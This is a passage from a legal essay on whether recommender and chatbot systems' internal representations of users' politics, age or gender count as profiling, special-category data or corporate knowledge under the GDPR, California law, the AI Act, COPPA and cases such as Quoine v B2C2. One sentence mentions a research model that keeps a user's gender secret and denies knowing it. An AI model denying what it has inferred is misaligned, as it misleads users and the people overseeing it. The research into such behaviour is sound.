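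"Who to follow" is almost certainly profiling, because it predicts which accounts a user will want to follow. Whether it is political profiling is less clear. The removal experiment suggests that political information affects the ranking, but no step in the system produces a conclusion such as "this user is conservative". The answer depends on whether evaluating someone's politics requires such a conclusion, or whether it is enough to treat users differently according to a measure that tracks their politics.

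Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe this as a difference between active and passive profiling, and place several of X's systems on a spectrum between the two. X's advertising system was at the active end because it let advertisers exclude people under labels such as "communist". Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system, is closer to the passive end. It publishes notes that users with different viewpoints find helpful, so it has to estimate each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. A political scale emerged from this process without being programmed in, and it matched traditional survey scales in 13 countries. Community Notes needs this scale to work. The follow recommender is even closer to the passive end because it would still work without the political direction. The GDPR doesn't distinguish active from passive profiling.

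Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited X's published code to trace how the 2025 version of its "For You" timeline selects and ranks posts. When X enables the annotation layer, its language model Grok attaches 13 annotations to each post, including a label for political inclination with values such as left, right and neutral. The released code does not use this label to rank or filter posts. A separate logging setting, off by default, records how many posts of each kind the system served to each viewer.

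Grok's explicit label doesn't affect recommendations in the released code, but the unlabelled direction in "Who to follow" probably does. Bekavac and Mayer think that labelling posts by identifiable users comes close to processing under Article 9. They couldn't tell from the code whether X uses the logged counts for advertising or to train other models. If X used them to judge a viewer's political interests, that would also be profiling.

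Classifying something as profiling has practical consequences. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that isn't based on profiling, and bans them from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A suggestion to follow an account hardly has such an effect, and neither does career advice that the dancer can ignore.

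### Whether the model itself holds the data

Regulators have also had to decide whether a trained model itself contains personal data about the people in its training set. The EDPB says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, the fixed numbers that training produces. It considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract such data from it, or obtain them through queries, using means reasonably likely to be used. It adds that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

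This test is a kind of decodability with a limit on the decoder, and it is less open-ended than "revealing". But it doesn't settle the ballet case, because the dancer wasn't in the training data as far as anyone knows, and the conclusion about her is in the activations rather than the parameters. A chatbot could process personal data in every conversation even if its parameters were completely anonymous. The opinion also expressly leaves Article 9 aside.

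X's embedding is an unusual case for the EDPB's test. The board observes that AI models usually contain no records that someone could isolate or link to a person, but an embedding of users consists of such records, because training gives each account its own position. X can look up a user's 256 numbers without an elaborate attack. To read the user's politics from them, X would need the left–right direction, which two academics approximated with a browser extension and public data.

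California's consumer privacy law, as amended by a 2024 act known as AB 1008, uses the ability to output information as its criterion. It states that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems that are "capable of outputting" it. This resembles the distinction between a conclusion that a model does not output and one that it cannot output. Cywiński and colleagues' secret-keeping model was capable of outputting the user's gender, despite its denials.

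The follow recommender outputs only other people's accounts. Those accounts are personal information about their owners, and a list of ten conservative politicians suggested to one user also reveals something about that user. In any case, AI systems are only one of the formats AB 1008 mentions. The amendment doesn't exempt a stored position just because the system never outputs it.

### Intended inferences and profiles

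The UK kept the wording of the GDPR when it left the EU, but its courts don't have to follow EU judgments made since the end of 2020. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office says in its AI guidance that whether an inference comes under Article 9 depends on how certain it is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately. An organisation that sets out to infer a protected trait, or to treat people differently because of one, comes under Article 9 even if the inference is uncertain.

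As far as outsiders know, X didn't set out to infer anyone's politics through "Who to follow", so whether the numbers representing a user are special category data would depend on how certain the inference is. A correlation of 0.887 means that the direction accounts for about 79% of the variation in the left–right scores. It will usually put users at the extremes on the correct side but often misplace those near the centre. Oddly, the same 256 numbers might then be special category data for a committed socialist and ordinary personal data for a moderate.

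California's law defines an inference as the derivation of information, assumptions or conclusions from facts, evidence or other data. This is broader than any of the philosophers' definitions discussed earlier, and it doesn't require a thinker, a reason or a sentence-like structure. In Opinion 20-303 (2022), the state's Attorney General concluded that consumers may ask a company for the inferences it has generated about them internally, even if it drew them from public information. For this right to apply, the company must have drawn the inference from the kinds of information the law covers, and it must use the inference to create a profile of the consumer. The opinion gives the example of a company that infers a customer's full postal code to deliver a package, which doesn't meet the second condition because the company isn't using the inference to build a profile.

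A stored position that predicts a user's preferences looks very much like part of a profile. What X would have to disclose is less clear. A user who received 256 numbers would learn nothing about their politics. A more useful disclosure, such as "we place you at 7 out of 10 on a left–right scale", would require X to find the direction and compute a score it may never have computed. The Attorney General's view that companies needn't reveal trade secrets may also limit what users get. The dancer would have a weaker claim than the X user. Her chatbot's "woman" state would be part of a profile if the company saved it to personalise later advice, but not if it disappeared after the conversation.

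### Identification and biometric data

In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a US appeals court ruled that an Illinois privacy law didn't cover Facebook's face signatures, which are internal representations of faces, because they couldn't identify anyone. To suggest whom users should tag, Facebook turned each face in a photograph into a string of numbers, the face signature, and compared it with stored templates of users who had the feature switched on. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him. He sued under the Illinois law, which restricts the collection of biometric identifiers, including scans of face geometry.

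The court reasoned that the word "identifier" implies that a face scan must be able to identify someone, although the law's list of identifiers doesn't say so. No one rebutted Meta's evidence that face signatures couldn't identify people who weren't users. On this reasoning, a face signature that revealed a man's ethnicity but couldn't single him out would fall outside the law. Case C-184/20 was almost the reverse, because everyone knew who the official was and the dispute concerned what else the data revealed.

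The EU's AI Act uses the word "infer" broadly in its definition of an AI system, which covers practically every neural network, and much more narrowly in its rules on people's emotions and traits. The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans systems that categorise individuals to deduce or infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Both bans concern inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the Act defines both kinds of system partly by their purpose.

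Neither ban covers X's recommender or a chatbot that represents a user's gender or mood from typed text, because follow links and typed text aren't biometric data. A call-centre voice assistant would be a harder case if its activations tracked anger in employees' voices and its replies became gentler as a result. It would be using biometric data in a workplace, but it is doubtful that the ban would apply if nobody built or used the assistant to recognise emotions.

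The rules therefore give different results for the systems discussed here:

| Rule | What decides the matter | X's follow recommender | Grok's label on posts | Chatbot's "woman" state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 9 | Whether the data can reveal a protected trait | Probably covered | Probably covered, for the posts' authors | Not covered, as gender isn't listed |
| GDPR definition of profiling | Use of data to evaluate a person | Covered, though perhaps not as political profiling | Covered if X uses it to assess people | Covered if it shapes advice to the user |
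| UK guidance on Article 9 | Certainty or intention | Depends on certainty | Probably covered, as X designed the label | Not covered, as gender isn't listed |
| California's rule on inferences | Use in building a profile | Probably covered | Covered if it feeds a profile | Covered only if the company saves it |
| AI Act bans | Biometric data and purpose | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

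### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU is revising several of these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The part that amends the AI Act has applied since July 2026 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), but the part that amends the GDPR is still a proposal. National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, and the final negotiations can start only after that. Until they finish, the rulings described above remain the law.

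White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments rejected the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. They accepted a new Article 88bis, which would let companies develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The privacy organisation noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that its safeguards only repeat duties companies already have. KIberblick notes that AI providers often rely on legitimate interest already, although whether this is legal is disputed. Article 88bis would matter less for X's political direction than it seems, because a legitimate interest doesn't lift the prohibition in Article 9.

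A separate Commission proposal, summarised in a briefing from the Council of the EU, would add an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. It would apply, subject to safeguards, where a company doesn't aim to process special category data but such data are "residually processed". The Court held in case C-252/21 that a company's aim is irrelevant, and the exception would make it relevant again. A company that finds such data in its model would have to remove them or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep them from being used to produce outputs. Whether a company has met the second requirement depends on whether the data causally affect the model's outputs, which researchers could check with an ablation.

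X could say that it never aimed to process political opinions through "Who to follow". It would have more trouble saying that it processed them only "residually", because in the reconstruction, removing left–right leaning changed the recommendations more than removing any other attribute.

### Would covering passive profiling outlaw much of AI?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say regulators face a "double bind", because applying the law to passive profiling would make a vast number of AI systems unlawful, while exempting it would invite abuse.

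*How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* (Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti, 2026) provides good evidence that the first problem extends beyond X. It reports that recommenders form a geometric representation of users' ideology from minimal data that almost every platform has. But applying the law to this representation adds less to a platform's obligations than the argument suggests. On the Court's reading, the behavioural data that go into the system can already be special category data, in which case the platform needs explicit consent or another exception before any training.

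Breaking Article 9 also doesn't mean that a system has to disappear. A platform can ask for consent, or it can remove the political information. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's experiment suggests that removal is affordable, since the suggested accounts still posted about the same topics. There are several practical difficulties, though:

- The researchers used political scores for thousands of users to find the direction, and they acknowledge that a platform could hardly compute such scores without itself breaking the GDPR. They propose training the recommender so that it can't predict the politics of public figures, but they haven't tested this.
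- An exception for detecting bias may not help much. In the negotiations on the AI Act, governments wanted to allow special category data for that purpose only where strictly necessary, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*.
- The method removes only linear traces. That is enough for the score, which is a weighted sum, but X then ranks the candidates with other models that could pick up non-linear ones.
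- The gain in diversity may not carry over to other platforms. In a similar experiment with recommendations of news media, Faverjon found that removing political information reduced diversity as well as political bias.

The first half of the dilemma is strongest if any correlation with a person's politics counts as revealing them. A recipe site's recommender might separate vegetarians from hunters, and that separation would correlate weakly with voting. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti agree that regulators would have to set a threshold. A sensible threshold would exclude the recipe site and include X, but a court would have to derive it from the word "revealing". The pharmacy case suggests that the Court doesn't want the threshold to be high.

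Few of the actual rules exempt a system solely because its designers had no political purpose. Such an exemption would let a company later find a direction in the network that tracks people's politics, sell advertising based on it, and remain exempt. A company that uses the direction to target conservatives is evaluating people's politics, which is profiling under Article 4(4) of the GDPR, and the Digital Services Act bans the resulting advertisements. Under the UK guidance, the company would be drawing the inference deliberately. It would also lose the proposed Omnibus exception, because it would now aim to process political opinions.

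An exemption based on intention would still leave a gap. Suppose an advertiser uploads a list of a party's donors and asks the platform to find similar users. The platform selects the accounts positioned closest to the donors', and the advertisements reach mostly that party's sympathisers. Nobody at the platform has looked for a left–right direction or needs to know that one exists. A rule based on the platform's aims might not cover this case, but a rule based on whether the data reveal politics, or on whether political information affects who sees the advertisement, would cover it.

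Regulators would also need access to the system to apply either kind of rule. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti needed 16 months of donated data to approximate one embedding. Bekavac and Mayer had X's published code but couldn't examine the models that score posts, because X hadn't released them.

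## When the law says that a system or its operator knows something

Article 9 of the GDPR can apply to a company that doesn't know what its data reveal. Many other laws apply only to someone who knew a particular fact. In contract law, for example, a buyer who made a mistake may be able to escape the contract if the seller knew about it. US children's privacy law imposes duties on the operator of a general-interest website who knows that a user is under 13.

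Because a neural network can't have legal duties, courts only need to decide whether the company that runs it knows something. Companies act through people, and courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. A network isn't an employee, so if a chatbot internally represents a dancer as a woman and nobody at the company has looked at that representation, the company has no person through whom it could know this.

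### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and wilful blindness

A Singapore case decided in 2005 concerned a website that had advertised laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66. Six customers ordered more than 1,600 of them, and whether they could hold the seller to that price depended on what they knew.

A person has actual knowledge of a pricing error if they realised that the price was a mistake. Nobody can observe this directly, so a court infers it from circumstances such as a customer's messages and experience. A person has constructive knowledge if a reasonable person in their position would have realised, even if they did not. Constructive knowledge would not meet the philosophical definitions discussed earlier, because it doesn't require belief.

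A customer who suspected an error and avoided checking would be wilfully blind. Singapore's courts call this "Nelsonian knowledge", after the admiral who held a telescope to his blind eye, and treat it as actual knowledge. US courts do much the same, but the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011) is strict: a person must believe that the fact is very likely true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

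### A trade at 250 times the market price

*Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) decided by four judges to one, is the leading case on what a company knows when its software acts alone. B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies on a platform run by Quoine. Its software normally set prices based on other traders' orders. B2C2's director, Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders to set a price.

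In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program stopped placing orders, and the remaining orders gradually ran out. On the night of 19 April, the platform wrongly calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their debts. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's fallback price. The customers paid about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate had been about 0.04.

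At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts rested on a mistake that B2C2 knew or ought to have known about. But nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades until they were over.

The majority considered the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. They asked whether Boonen had known, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit this. The trial judge had found that he hadn't, and that he chose the price to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in extreme conditions. Boonen realised that an error could cause such a trade, but he hadn't considered the circumstances in any detail.

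Lord Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would obviously have recognised a breakdown, since Boonen himself did as soon as he saw them. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them don't accept every result of an obvious malfunction. He would have let Quoine cancel the trades because B2C2 could return the money without loss and nobody suggested that cancelling would harm anyone else.

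The majority thought this would give the parties a last look at the price, although they had chosen to trade without one. That is a strong argument about this contract, but the majority's test is very demanding as an account of knowledge, because a programmer who foresees that a trade *might* result from a mistake doesn't meet it. The majority also didn't need all of its discussion of knowledge to reach the result, because it held that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would work, not about the terms of the contract. A mistake of that kind doesn't make a contract void at common law, whatever the other side knows.

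### Conclusions that no programmer foresaw

The majority described B2C2's software as deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input and does only what its programmer has programmed it to do. A neural network can have the first property without the second. For example, X's follow recommender always gives the same score for the same positions, but its political direction apparently came from training and not from a programmer.

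Looking to the programmer's state of mind makes sense only if the programmer chose the behaviour in question. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose mental state matters when such a system makes a contract. The same difficulty arises for any system that learns its behaviour from data, even if it is deterministic.

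Suppose a company uses a language model to trade, and the model accepts an absurdly good offer. Researchers later find a state in its activations that represents the price as an error. When they replace it with one that represents a normal price, the model no longer hurries to accept. By the tests in the earlier sections, this is good evidence that the model had worked out that the other side was making a mistake.

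On the majority's approach, the company still didn't know unless someone who wrote or ran the system did. The result would change if an employee discovered the pattern and let the model keep exploiting it, because the majority counted knowledge gained after the programming. On Lord Mance's approach, the company would probably have to give up the trade, but only because a reasonable trader would have spotted the error. It wouldn't matter whether the model had represented anything about the error.

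Lord Mance's test therefore works like the human simulator in the SmartVault example. It attributes to the company what a person would conclude from the circumstances, not what the machine concluded. If the model had detected a mistake from patterns in thousands of orders that no human trader would notice, neither approach would treat the company as knowing about it.

The probe's findings would matter only under a rule that treated software like an employee. There is a reasonable case for such a rule, because without it a company could avoid responsibility by replacing traders who notice mistakes with models that detect them too. But a company is normally responsible for what its employees know partly because they can tell the company. A model can act on a conclusion it never outputs, without anyone at the company being able to learn of it in time.

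### Does a platform know which users are children?

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the main US law in this area, requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It applies to services directed at children, and to any other service whose operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting such information from a child. A recommender that predicts what people want to watch could easily learn to separate children from adults. A practical question is whether its operator would then have actual knowledge, even if the recommender never outputs that distinction.

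The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, gave a partial answer in a February 2026 enforcement policy statement on tools that check users' ages, including tools that only infer a likely age from other signals. If such a tool identifies a user as 11, the operator has actual knowledge that the user is a child. Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026) points out that the operator may then have to get a parent's consent or delete the user's data.

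The FTC's example covers an operator that asked for an age and got one. In the recommender, the same information might be spread across hundreds of numbers that nobody has read. Under the most natural reading of "actual knowledge", the operator doesn't know these users' ages, even if the recommender uses them to choose cartoons.

This gives platforms a reason not to check. The FTC has removed one obstacle by promising not to take action against general-audience services that collect data without a parent's consent to determine a user's age. The services must use the data only for this purpose, delete them promptly and take reasonable steps to choose an accurate method, among other conditions. But they still have the duties that follow once a check identifies a child.

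#### The case against Meta

Twenty-nine US states accused Meta of breaking COPPA on Facebook and Instagram. In its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered several kinds of evidence that Meta knew particular users were under 13, and left all of them for trial.

Some users had changed their date of birth to make themselves under 13. An employee had called this "explicit knowledge", but Meta produced evidence that about 70% of such accounts seemed to belong to people who were involved in fraud and wanted Meta to delete their history. Human reviewers had suspended other accounts because of their photographs. Meta replied that it had told reviewers to suspend an account whenever they were unsure, so a suspension showed only that they had suspicions.

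The evidence closest to an internal inference was "soft-matching", in which Meta's systems predict that two accounts belong to the same person. If Meta had already suspended one account as a child's, a match suggested that the other was a child's too. The states argued that Meta was wilfully blind because it chose not to act on these matches. According to an internal memo from 2020, the company's approach "incentivizes not knowing", and using soft-matching for advertising was hard to defend if Meta didn't also use it to manage ages.

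The comparison between advertising and age checks is a good argument, because a company that relies on a prediction to make money has shown that it considers the prediction good enough to act on. However, a match accurate enough for choosing advertisements may still be wrong about many individuals. Meta argued that soft-matching was only probabilistic and reached 99% accuracy only in limited situations.

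Suppose 2% of a platform's 10 million users are under 13, and a model flags 90% of these children along with 5% of everyone else. It flags 180,000 children and 490,000 other users, so only 27% of flagged users are children. The operator knows that the list contains many children, but not that any particular person on it is one. A court can find that a company *probably knew* a user was a child, which is different from finding that it knew the user was *probably a child*.

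The court also distinguished knowledge about individuals from knowledge about the whole audience. According to an internal document, about 5 million of Facebook's monthly US web visitors were under 13. The court treated this as evidence that the platform was partly directed at children, which is a separate basis for applying COPPA and doesn't require actual knowledge.

There was no verdict on soft-matching because Meta settled with the 29 states for $17.1 billion (Law360's *Top Takeaways From Meta's $17B Kid Safety Deal*). TikTok also settled a federal COPPA case, for $400 million (Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*). The District Court did reject Meta's argument that knowledge gained after collecting a child's data is irrelevant. So if a company probes its recommender years after collecting a user's data and identifies the user as a child, COPPA's duties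 could begin then.

#### Laws that assign knowledge

Legislators can avoid disputes about what a company knew by defining when it counts as knowing something. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025 to take effect in 2027, requires operating systems to send apps a signal with the user's age range. The act treats a developer that receives the signal as having actual knowledge of that range, even if the developer deliberately ignores it. The signal is based on what someone entered when setting up the device, so the law can treat a developer as knowing an age range that is wrong.

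The Act makes an exception if the developer has "clear and convincing" internal information that the user's age is different. It is unclear whether activations that nobody has read would count. A stored prediction that the developer's staff consult would be much more likely to count.

The Senate versions of two US bills, COPPA 2.0 and the Kids Online Safety Act, would move closer to constructive knowledge by making an operator responsible if a user's age was "fairly implied". Reason Foundation's *Congress doesn’t need to abandon the “actual knowledge” standard* opposes the change and describes the current law as covering only platforms that someone has directly informed of a user's age. That description is too narrow, because the District Court confirmed that circumstantial evidence can prove actual knowledge and that wilful blindness also counts. The bills would still make a difference in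 the recommender's case. If it separated children from adults because the children watched cartoons and wrote about primary school, a reasonable operator could have drawn the same conclusion from that evidence, whether or not anyone examined the activations.

### Scanning that no person sees

Surveillance law raises the related question of whether a machine can intrude on someone's privacy if no human sees what it finds. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government. Kerr's *Searches and Seizures in a Digital World* (2005) proposes that computer data are searched only when they reach an output device, such as a monitor. On this view, if a police program scanned a million emails and displayed three, the police would have searched only those three.

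Under the same rule, if the activations of a government's neural network represented a traveller as a member of some religion, that wouldn't count as a search until a researcher displayed a probe's result on a screen. The test is clear, but it ignores whether the representation affects what the system does. The system might single the traveller out for questioning because of that representation, even if no official ever saw it.

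A common reply is that the exposure rule was more reasonable when human attention limited how much the police could examine. With cheap storage and automated analysis, they could copy everything a suspect has and let software sort through it. Kerr's original article argued that copying data isn't a seizure, which would make this easier, but he later revised that position. Ferguson (2024) would instead base the analysis on an old principle against rummaging. Software that searches all of someone's data for anything incriminating seems to be rummaging, even if it displays only the incriminating material.

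US courts haven't settled how much legal weight to give a machine's finding. In *United States v Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known images of child abuse, and an officer opened them without a warrant although nobody at Google had looked at them. A federal appeals court held that this was an unlawful search, because the officer learned more by looking than he knew from the match. That reasoning suggests that a machine's classification of content isn't equivalent to a person seeing it. Other appeals courts have allowed such searches.

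In *Big Brother Watch v UK* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered British intelligence agencies' bulk interception of communications. The Court divided the process into stages: intercepting and initially storing the communications, filtering them automatically, having analysts examine the selected ones, and keeping or sharing the results. It held that the right to private life applies at every stage, but that the interference grows as the process goes on and the need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst examines information about a particular person.

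This approach fits unspoken conclusions better than Kerr's because it doesn't depend on a single moment of exposure. Automated analysis of someone's messages would count as an interference with their privacy, and a human reading the result would make the interference more serious. But the Court was deciding how far a state had interfered with people's privacy, not what the state knew. A government could interfere with someone's privacy through a model's internal inference without any official knowing what that inference was.

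### Does the ability to look end the plea of ignorance?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that a company can't credibly plead ignorance of profiling by its own systems once researchers have tools that show which parts of a network track users' politics. Whether this follows depends on which standard of knowledge the law applies.

| What the operator has done | Actual knowledge | Wilful blindness | Constructive knowledge |
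|---|---|---|---|
| Has the tools to look, but no particular suspicion | No | No | Only if a reasonable operator would have looked |
| Strongly suspects that the system tracks politics, and blocks a test | Only if wilful blindness counts | Yes | Probably |
| Has tested the system and found that it tracks politics | Yes for the system, no for individual users | Possibly, if it then avoids learning more | Yes for the system |
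| Has read a reliable result for a particular user | Yes | Not needed | Yes |

Actual knowledge requires someone to have looked, or to have learned the result from someone who did. A company doesn't know everything it could find out. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also describe platforms as "knowingly" using political dimensions if regulators don't act, but the existence of the tools doesn't show that platforms know they are doing so.

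However, their research could change what X knows. An engineer at X who reads it has good reason to think that the follow recommender tracks users' politics. If X then stopped its staff from running the test, the states' argument against Meta would apply to X too. Neglecting to run the test would probably not be enough under *Global-Tech*, which requires deliberate steps, not just carelessness.

The claim is strongest under constructive knowledge, and EU law comes close to that standard when it sets fines. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that regulators can fine a company under the GDPR only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A company meets that test if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, even if its management knew nothing about it. Ignorance is therefore no defence to the breach of Article 9 itself and only a limited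 defence to the fine. As tests for political directions become easier to run and better known, a platform that hasn't run one will find it harder to show that it wasn't negligent.

A platform could reply that it had no lawful way to look, since Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's method used political scores for thousands of ordinary users. That reply is partly justified, because nobody has offered platforms an equivalent of the FTC's promise on age checks, but it doesn't excuse a platform from running simpler tests. X could check whether its recommender places left-wing and right-wing members of parliament in different regions, using only the party labels they stand for election under. That would show whether the system tracks politics without scoring any ordinary user.
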